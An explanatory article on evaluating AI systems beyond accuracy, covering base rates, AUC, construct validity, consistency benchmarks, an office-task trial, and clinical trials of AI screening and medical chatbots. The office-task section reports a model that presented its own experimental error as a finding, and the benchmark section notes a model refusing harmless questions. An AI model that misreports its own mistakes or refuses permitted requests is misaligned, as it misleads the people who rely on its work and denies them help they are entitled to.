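# Evaluating AI systems beyond accuracy and precision

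## What accuracy and precision measure, and what they leave out

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how well it performs or what effects it has. The usual method is to compare the system's outputs with reference answers. Developers test a medical classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on scans that have already been diagnosed. They test a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known score is accuracy, the share of all outputs that match the reference answers. Precision is the share of truly positive cases among those the system flags as positive.

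Accuracy and precision describe a system's outputs on a set of test cases. They do not cover what happens when people misread an output, when a hospital or a welfare office acts on it, or when the system receives inputs that nobody tested. Researchers use other methods to study those questions. In a user study, people use the system while researchers observe or measure the result. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get the AI, so they can attribute any difference in results to it. An impact assessment is a structured inquiry into whom a system will affect and how. A guarantee is a mathematical statement that a property holds, always or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. Most of these take far more work than a benchmark run, and evaluations usually start with an accuracy score.

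### Hits, misses and false alarms

A system that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose 10,000 people take a test for an illness that 1% of them have, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill and negative for 95% of the healthy. The results fall into the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Test flags the person | Test does not flag the person | Total |
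|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Accuracy is the share of all people whose result is correct, (90 + 9,405) / 10,000, or about 95%. Precision is the share of people with a positive result who are ill, 90 / (90 + 495), or about 15%, so about 85 of every 100 people who test positive are healthy.

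A program that answers "healthy" every time would be right about 9,900 of the 10,000 people. Its accuracy is 99%, four points higher than the real test's, but it finds none of the sick people, so its sensitivity is zero. Its precision is undefined because it never flags anyone.

The cause of both oddities is the base rate, meaning how common the illness is among the people who take the test. Precision depends on it directly:

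precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the same test, precision rises to 67% at a base rate of 10% and to 95% if half the people are ill, but falls below 2% if only one in a thousand is. Accuracy stays between 92% and 95% across this range. A developer who builds a test set with equal numbers of ill and healthy people, a natural choice when cases are scarce, can therefore report 95% precision for a test that will be wrong about most of the people it flags in the general population.

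Many systems produce a score, such as a risk between 0 and 1, and someone else chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. A lower threshold detects more ill people but also causes more false alarms among healthy people. The AUC, or "area under the curve", summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people with a false alarm as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. For example, suppose two ill people score 0.9 and 0.6, and three healthy people score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill person has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy person, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

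AUC depends only on how a system ranks cases, so dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged, even though a patient's stated risk would fall from 60% to 6%. AUC also does not depend on the base rate, so a system with an excellent AUC can still have a precision of 15% at the threshold a clinic adopts.

### What the scores take for granted

Anyone who judges a system in use by one of these numbers alone assumes that the answer key is correct, that the test cases resemble the ones the system will encounter, that all errors are equally serious, that the output is itself the outcome of interest, and that the cases do not change in response to the prediction. Each assumption often fails, and its failure requires a different kind of evaluation.

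Answer keys come from people and records, so they can contain mistakes. The key for a set of scans may be one doctor's reading, and the key for a fraud detector may list the people investigators caught, who are not the same group as the people who committed fraud. A system that reproduces a key's mistakes is scored as correct. Evaluators can build a better key by having several experts settle each case together, or by following cases long enough to learn the outcome, as when doctors wait to see which patients develop a disease.

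Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system is tested on and the cases it handles in use. It can come from a different camera, a different country, or the passage of time. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a statement that a system works well is incomplete until it names the users and environments for which that is true. Evaluators can test the system on site, or seek a guarantee that covers a whole range of inputs instead of a sample. Records from systems already in use also help, but a system with more users has more chances to fail, as Lin and colleagues point out, so a count of failures means little until it is divided by the amount of use.

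Accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so in the screening example it ranks the useless program that always answers "healthy" above the test. The program misses 100 ill people and raises no false alarms, while the test misses 10 and raises 495. The test therefore avoids 90 misses but adds 495 false alarms, which makes it the better choice whenever a miss is more than 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm (495 / 90). Somebody has to decide how much weight each error should get, and an impact assessment is one way to involve the people the errors would harm. Fairness measures address the related question of who those people are by comparing error rates between groups.

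Accuracy and precision also leave out the effect an output has. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody understands it and acts on it, and chatbots that identify illnesses well on their own have been much less helpful to people who consult them. The system and its users produce the outcome together, so it can't be checked against an answer key. User studies and randomised trials can measure it because they test the person and the system together.

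Predictions can also change the thing they predict. If a navigation app forecasts a traffic jam and drivers avoid the road, the forecast turns out wrong because it was useful. It is more worrying when a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient will do badly, doctors hold back treatment, and the patient does badly, the prediction counts as correct. A model's AUC can therefore rise while patients' outcomes get worse. Checking predictions against results cannot expose this problem, so evaluators have to compare people's outcomes when decision-makers have the prediction and when they do not.

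### Construct validity

A test can meet all five conditions and still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl first formulated it in 1955. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to language models. A capability such as mathematical reasoning is a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. Evaluators can only infer it from scores on particular sets of problems.

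Two checks make the inference testable. Convergent validity requires tests of the same construct to agree, so a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should tend to do well on others. Discriminant validity requires tests of different constructs to come apart. If scores on a set of long word problems follow scores on a reading test as closely as they follow other mathematics scores, the word problems may be measuring reading. The simplest mathematical version is the latent factor model, in which each benchmark score is a sum of two parts:

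score = loading × capability + error

The loading measures how strongly the benchmark reflects the capability, and the error is whatever is specific to that benchmark. If the scores are standardized and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. For example, benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. When a set of supposed mathematics benchmarks does not fit any such pattern, there is no single "mathematical ability" for a leaderboard to rank.

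*Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one aspect of construct validity. According to a summary of the review in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with any statistical testing, and 21.7% had no definition of the phenomenon their makers claimed to measure.

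The missing statistics matter when scores are close. A model that gets 90% on a benchmark of 500 questions has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, treating the questions as a random sample, so a rival at 92% may be no better. A missing definition is harder to fix later, because without one nobody can check whether the questions cover the whole phenomenon or only the part that was easy to write questions about. The review's figures describe what benchmark makers did and reported. They do not prove that the other 84% of benchmarks are invalid, but readers have to take the validity of most of them on trust. *Measuring what Matters* warns that weak links between tasks and claims can misdirect research and policy, and offers benchmark makers a checklist.

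### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Two tests from November 2026 show how much a headline score can leave out, even before any user is involved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) examines whether models that solve very hard problems also answer easy questions every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark has 544 such questions, more than half of which include an image. They are grouped into 136 families of four, and each family tests the same skill with different names, layouts or details.

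The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. For the stricter score, they calculated the chance that four of the six tries, drawn at random, would all be correct, then multiplied the chances for the four questions in a family. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83% on that question. There are 15 ways to pick four tries from six, and five of them exclude the wrong answer, so the chance of four correct tries is one in three. Even if the model answers the other three questions correctly every time, its score for the family is 33%.

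The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. On the strict score they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small gaps between models on a single try widened on consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency, partly because it refused a few harmless questions. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 69% on a single try to 19% on the strict score.

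Some of this fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of 16 independent tries would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, scored 97.8% on single tries and 97.5% when four tries at the same question all had to be right, so it mostly failed the same few questions each time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

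A failure on one question reveals surprisingly little about how a model will do on the others in the same family. For each of the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed only one question and answered the other three correctly on every try. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A benchmark with only one version of each question could have included or omitted that variant by chance.

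Using a language model to sort the wrong answers, the researchers estimated that 73% were due to errors in visual perception. Extra reasoning time did little to prevent such errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

These results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a panel had already failed it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the tasks in a study differ from those left out. The panel consisted mostly of older models, and 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so the newer models' successes are informative too. The test also doesn't show that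 people are more reliable than models. Four people answered the original question in each family once each and got 91% right, which is below the best models' score on a single try. The researchers didn't ask them to repeat the task or answer the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. Writing a sound answer key is also hard, even for questions that a person answers in about a minute. After dropping the questions that people found difficult, the researchers discarded another 115 of the remaining 251 families for ambiguity, wrong reference answers and similar faults.

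### A trial at the office

Humanity's First Exam still consists of short questions with known answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried models on its own staff's work. Its researchers had come to doubt that even expensive benchmarks could forecast automation. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives the example of OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that took hundreds of experts to build and that models mastered shortly after its release.

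In an October 2026 run, six models received 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background information a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch's staff scored the work against a rubric of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and counted a task as fit for automation only if the model scored 100%.

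Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A checker who looked only at whether the report contained a finding would have passed it. By Epoch's standard, a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

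The November test included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two and four others on Epoch's work tasks. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's ranking of general ability.

The tasks are realistic, but eleven tasks from one research organisation cannot represent office work in general, and the people whose jobs are in question set the standard. The set of tasks also changes. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove each task that models can do well, the average score will understate how much of the job AI can already do.

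### The case for conventional scores

Hong and colleagues say their test takes more work than most standard benchmarks. Humanity's First Exam collected 58,752 answers from 18 models, and a program graded them all. A team can run a test like that after every change to a model. Because the questions stay fixed, a drop in the score indicates a regression, meaning the new version fails at a task the old one could do. Progress shows up just as quickly. On single tries at the same questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 93%. A field study could not have distinguished the two versions as fast, and both might have been out of use by the time a slow one finished.

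Archiwaranguprok and colleagues criticize capability benchmarks but grant that verifiable answers allow rapid iteration. They object that developers then concentrate on subjects with verifiable answers, and that models with similar capability scores can affect their users quite differently. These objections justify adding other measurements but not abandoning capability benchmarks, since a system that is usually wrong on a fair test will rarely serve its users well.

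Accuracy scores reported by different parties may not be comparable. In 2024 the developer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported an accuracy of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the model on the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings, such as the wording of the instructions, which evaluators often do not publish. Many neighbouring models on leaderboards are less than ten points apart, so a ranking is reliable only when one party has tested all the models in the same way.

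### Three layers of evaluation

A common way to arrange the different kinds of evaluation comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). Its main idea is borrowed from safety engineering. Engineers once judged a plant or machine by checking each component for faults and adding up the results, but this method fails when software and people interact freely. Weidinger and colleagues therefore proposed three layers of evaluation, each taking in more of the system's surroundings. Capability evaluation examines the system and its technical parts, human interaction evaluation examines what happens between the system and the people who use it, and systemic impact evaluation examines effects on institutions and society.

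For misinformation, a capability test can establish how often a model produces false statements. Finding out whether those statements deceive anyone takes a study of users, because the answer depends on who is reading, for what purpose, and whether the application labels its content as machine-made. Whether the statements damage public knowledge also depends on how people share information and whether there are institutions that check facts. A model that produces false statements more often than another might therefore do less harm if the two are used in different settings.

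The boundaries between the layers are gradual, and Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers by importance or order them in time. Evaluators can work on all three at once. The scheme also distinguishes measuring more than accuracy from studying more than the system itself. Humanity's First Exam and Epoch's office tasks both belong to the capability layer because they test models working alone. A mathematical proof about a neural network's outputs also belongs there. A trial of a screening program in a working clinic belongs to the human interaction layer, even if it measures accuracy.

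## Screening for eye disease and breast cancer

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms to find a disease early. When the test is a photograph or an X-ray, a specialist has to read every image, although most show nothing wrong, and many health systems are short of specialists. Developers have built image classifiers to take over some of this reading. Two of these classifiers have gone through long evaluations in working clinics. In Thailand, researchers watched nurses use a Google system that detects eye disease. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI, then followed them for two years to see who developed a cancer that screening had not found.

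### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness unless doctors find and treat it early. In 2016 Google researchers published a neural network trained on more than 128,000 retinal photographs. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, it detected cases serious enough for referral with a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93% on two test sets, and individual ophthalmologists did no better.

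Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, and it aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an April 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. The answer typically came one or two weeks later, and the whole process could take up to ten weeks. The AI could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

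In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics over eight months. They studied screening with and without the AI to see which steps it changed.

Beede and colleagues also asked the nurses what they wanted from the system. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease in a photograph but not to judge its severity, and they hoped to learn from the system's readings. Several said that doctors tended to dismiss their assessments ("They don't believe us," one told the researchers) and that a matching result from the AI could back them up.

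The most serious problem was image quality. A blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease, so the developers had designed the system to reject any image below a certain quality as "ungradable". The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs, and they were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph of an eye that looked healthy to them.

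Under the study's original referral rule, anyone with an ungradable image had to see an ophthalmologist at another clinic on another day. That was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes how the team changed the rule during the study. Specialists began reviewing the ungradable images together with the patient's medical records to decide whether the trip was necessary. This spared some patients a journey and a day's worry without any change to the neural network.

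Internet connections were another bottleneck, because the clinics had to upload each image for processing. An upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With one photograph per eye, that is two to three minutes per patient, or 20 to 30 patients an hour at best. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in its first two hours.

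When the system worked, nurses could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients did not care much whether a person or a machine read their images.

Observing the workflow can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for. Even a perfectly labelled set of retinal photographs contains no information about upload times or the distance to the nearest ophthalmologist. Observation is much weaker at establishing how common a problem is, or how much of it the AI caused. Beede and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company that built the system, visited 11 clinics in two provinces and had no comparison group of clinics without it. The patients had also agreed to close observation and medical supervision, so conditions differed slightly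 from ordinary care.

### High accuracy in the same programme

The fieldwork accompanied a prospective study, which enrols patients and collects results during screening instead of running the system on stored images. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) analysed results from 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its reading and referral advice during the visit, and a regional retina specialist also read every image as a safety measure. A separate panel of retina specialists provided the reference readings used to judge the system.

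For sight-threatening disease, the system's accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the regional specialists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its sensitivity was clearly higher (91.4% compared with 84.8%), while its specificity was practically equal (95.4% compared with 95.5%). Its precision was 79%, compared with 76%.

These figures are compatible with the nurses' complaints, mainly because the accuracy calculation leaves out ungradable images. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, and the system rejects the images of 200 and reads 95% of the other 800 correctly. Its accuracy is 95%, but only 760 of the 1,000 people, or 76%, get a correct result. The developers could probably raise the accuracy by rejecting more difficult images, but then fewer people would get an answer. An evaluation of any system that can decline to answer therefore needs to report how often it declines.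 Raumviboonsuk and colleagues did count ungradable images as a reason for referral, along with eye disease and poor vision, and referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) in total.

Accuracy also doesn't measure time or travel. A correct reading counts the same whether the patient waits five minutes or five hours for it, and whether or not it spares them a trip. The 2020 headlines about a system that was accurate in the laboratory but failed in real life were only half right, because the system also read images about as well as specialists in real clinics. The problems were getting images it would accept, sending them, and deciding what to do with the patients whose images it rejected.

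The prospective study had no comparison group screened without the AI, so it could not show that the AI made patients better off. In a commentary published with the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called several of the supposed advantages "implied but unproven", including that patients would be more likely to keep a specialist appointment if they heard about it on the spot. They also pointed out that the Thai programme's usual image graders are not retina specialists, so combining them with AI might work less well than the combination in the study. A referral also does little good if no specialist is available to see the patient.

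### The eye system since 2020

Google kept developing the system and has licensed it to partners in India and Thailand. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* set out a plan for these partners to provide 6 million screenings over ten years at no cost to patients. Google expects about 1 million of these to be in Thailand. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that the system had provided more than one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026, and that patients can now get a result in as little as two minutes.

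The system's accuracy seems to have held up after this expansion. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients the system had screened. For severe or worse disease, its sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. The system graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, which is still serious enough for a referral. Brant and colleagues recommend this kind of check after deployment for all such systems. It is a good safeguard against distribution shift because the images come from the clinics where the system is in use.

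Several of the researchers on the Indian study worked for Google, however, and the study again measured accuracy. The number of screenings measures how much the system was used, not how many people kept their sight. The Croatian *Roadmap* notes that most of the evidence on AI eye screening concerns diagnostic accuracy and that few trials have measured outcomes for patients. Research on breast screening has gone further in measuring these outcomes.

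### The MASAI trial

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, because one may see what the other misses. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes the workload this creates. Radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and there are too few of them. An AI system that could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader would save a great deal of work, provided that it did not cause more cancers to be missed.

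The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested this idea. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups. Two radiologists read the control group's mammograms in the usual way. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial tested the combined work of software and radiologists.

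The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round was due. Radiologists' readings don't record the tumours they overlook. Counting interval cancers helps fill this gap, because many overlooked tumours grow, cause symptoms and are diagnosed later. Interval cancers also matter in themselves, because they tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds.

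The table combines the results from Gommers and colleagues with the trial's detection rates, which come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

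Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. At least one radiologist still read each mammogram, so it could hardly have fallen by more than half. In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm.

Accuracy works out at about 98% in both groups, slightly less than a program would have scored by calling every woman healthy.

### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Most trials are designed to show that a new treatment is better. A non-inferiority trial suits a method that has some other advantage. If AI-supported screening misses no more cancers than double reading, the 44% reduction in work is reason enough to adopt it.

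The researchers divided the interval cancer rate with AI by the rate without it:

ratio = 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88

A ratio below 1 favours the AI. Because the two groups of women might have differed by chance, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, a range of values for the true ratio that are reasonably compatible with the data. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior if the whole interval lay below 1.20. It met this criterion, with the upper end of the interval just below the limit.

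A margin of 20% means accepting a possible increase of up to 0.35 interval cancers per 1,000 women in return for the saving in work. Statistics cannot establish whether that is a fair exchange. With a margin of 15%, the same data would have failed the test, because the confidence interval extends to 1.18. Readers of a non-inferiority trial therefore need to check the margin and whether the researchers fixed it before they saw the results. In MASAI, the analysis followed the trial's protocol.

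### Twelve per cent fewer interval cancers

*AI support in breast cancer screening*, the announcement from Lund University, which ran the trial, reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. This restates the ratio of 0.88 and correctly describes the women in the trial, with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. It is a much less secure prediction of what AI would do elsewhere, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

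The difference between two counts of rare, independent events typically varies by chance by about the square root of their sum. Here the sum is 175, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13, which is more than the 11 observed. Gommers and colleagues give a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 41% of such trials. The trial is good evidence that AI did not make interval cancers much more common, but weak evidence that it made them rarer.

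Lund University also emphasized that the AI group had fewer interval cancers of dangerous kinds. It had 75 invasive cancers against 89 in the other group, 38 large ones against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. All three counts were lower in the AI group, but they overlap because one tumour can be invasive, large and aggressive. The largest difference is 16 cancers, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10. Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as descriptions.

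The rise in sensitivity has better statistical support, with a p-value of 0.031. It held across age groups and levels of breast density, and for invasive cancers. But sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had the control group's interval cancer rate of 1.76, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, compared with the control group's 73.8%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, and its value depends on whether finding them helped the women who had them.

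### Why finding more cancers may not help

Some cancers would never cause symptoms in the patient's lifetime, because they grow very slowly or stop growing. Diagnosing one of these is called overdiagnosis. The patient goes through surgery or other treatment, and lives with the fear of cancer, for no benefit. Overdiagnosis differs from a false alarm because the tumour is real and a laboratory will confirm it. It therefore counts as a correct detection, so neither precision nor specificity can reveal it. Doctors usually can't recognise it in an individual patient either, because they treat the tumour and never learn how it would have developed untreated.

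Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Bad Medicine Even Worse* made this objection to an earlier Google system for reading mammograms. It argued that if screening already finds many harmless tumours, software that learns to imitate and then outdo radiologists could make the problem worse. Survival statistics don't settle the matter, because a woman whose cancer is found three years earlier will live three years longer after her diagnosis even if the earlier diagnosis doesn't change when she dies.

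In MASAI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group, or about 75 more in total, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Most of the extra tumours therefore probably had counterparts in the control group that were still undetected after two years. Some of those counterparts would appear at the next screening round or later, which would mean the AI had found similar tumours early, but others might never have appeared. MASAI's results don't show how many there were of each.

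The European expert panel thinks early detection is the more likely explanation. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which in the panel's view suggests a real clinical benefit. Early detection is also supported by the fact that sensitivity did not rise for cancer in situ, abnormal cells that have not invaded the surrounding tissue and in some women never will. These arguments are reasonable, but a slow-growing tumour that would never have caused harm is also likely to be small and confined to the breast when a mammogram reveals it. Further follow-up could distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If the AI had mostly found cancers early, and both groups had the same kind of screening from then on, later rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group. If the AI group still had more diagnoses in total many years later, overdiagnosis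 would be the better explanation.

### Deaths, other countries and other software

Breast screening aims to prevent deaths, but MASAI can't show whether AI prevents any, because two years is too short and breast cancer deaths are too rare for a difference to emerge among 106,000 women. Researchers can measure interval cancers sooner, so they use those as a substitute.

Even perfect reading would not eliminate interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69% of cases, the radiologists could see no sign of the cancer even with hindsight. If the same share applied in Sweden, only about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers would have been visible to a radiologist at screening.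 Avoiding 11 of those would be a considerable achievement, but hard to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size.

The result depends on the screening programme too. MASAI compared AI support with double reading in Sweden, where radiologists recall few women for further tests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 participants, included in an interim analysis, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI support and 2.0% without it. In a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI can't save a second reading, and radiologists who recall more women might respond differently to the AI's marks.

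Software changes faster than trials can evaluate it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of stored mammograms, compared it with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. An upgrade can therefore appear to improve detection of cancers that radiologists already catch without helping with those they miss.

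A high score leads to a diagnosis only if the radiologists recall the woman and further tests find the tumour. In the Norwegian data, the older version gave its top score to almost half of the interval cancers, but in MASAI, where a top score brought a second reader, interval cancers fell by an estimated 12%. The two populations differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Other trials have used the score differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. This might find more cancers, but it does not replace either human reading. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, which appeared in the Lancet in December 2026, used AI to choose women for an additional MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use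 of Supplemental MRI*, reports on women whose mammograms were negative but whom the AI rated as high risk. Those who also had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower. MRI can reveal tumours that a mammogram does not show, so this approach might prevent interval cancers that better reading can't. It may also find more tumours that would never have caused harm.

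Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in breast screening, according to Lund University. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says adopting it takes little more than connecting the software to existing computer systems. Starting was harder in the Thai clinics, which had poor lighting, slow connections, and no second reader comparable to a radiologist on site when the software could not produce a result.

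## Medical advice from chatbots

In eye and breast screening, a nurse or radiologist receives the AI's output and decides what happens next. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have to decide for themselves what to mention, whether to believe the reply, and whether to call an ambulance or wait until morning. The models behind chatbots get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford that tested whether this knowledge helps the people who ask.

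### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about patients at home, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five options was best: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key.

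The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants each did up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

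When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in about 47%, according to Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The abstract of the Oxford paper describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" at both naming conditions and choosing a course of action, but they were clearly worse at naming conditions.

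The four groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. Participants chose correctly in 43% of cases overall, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

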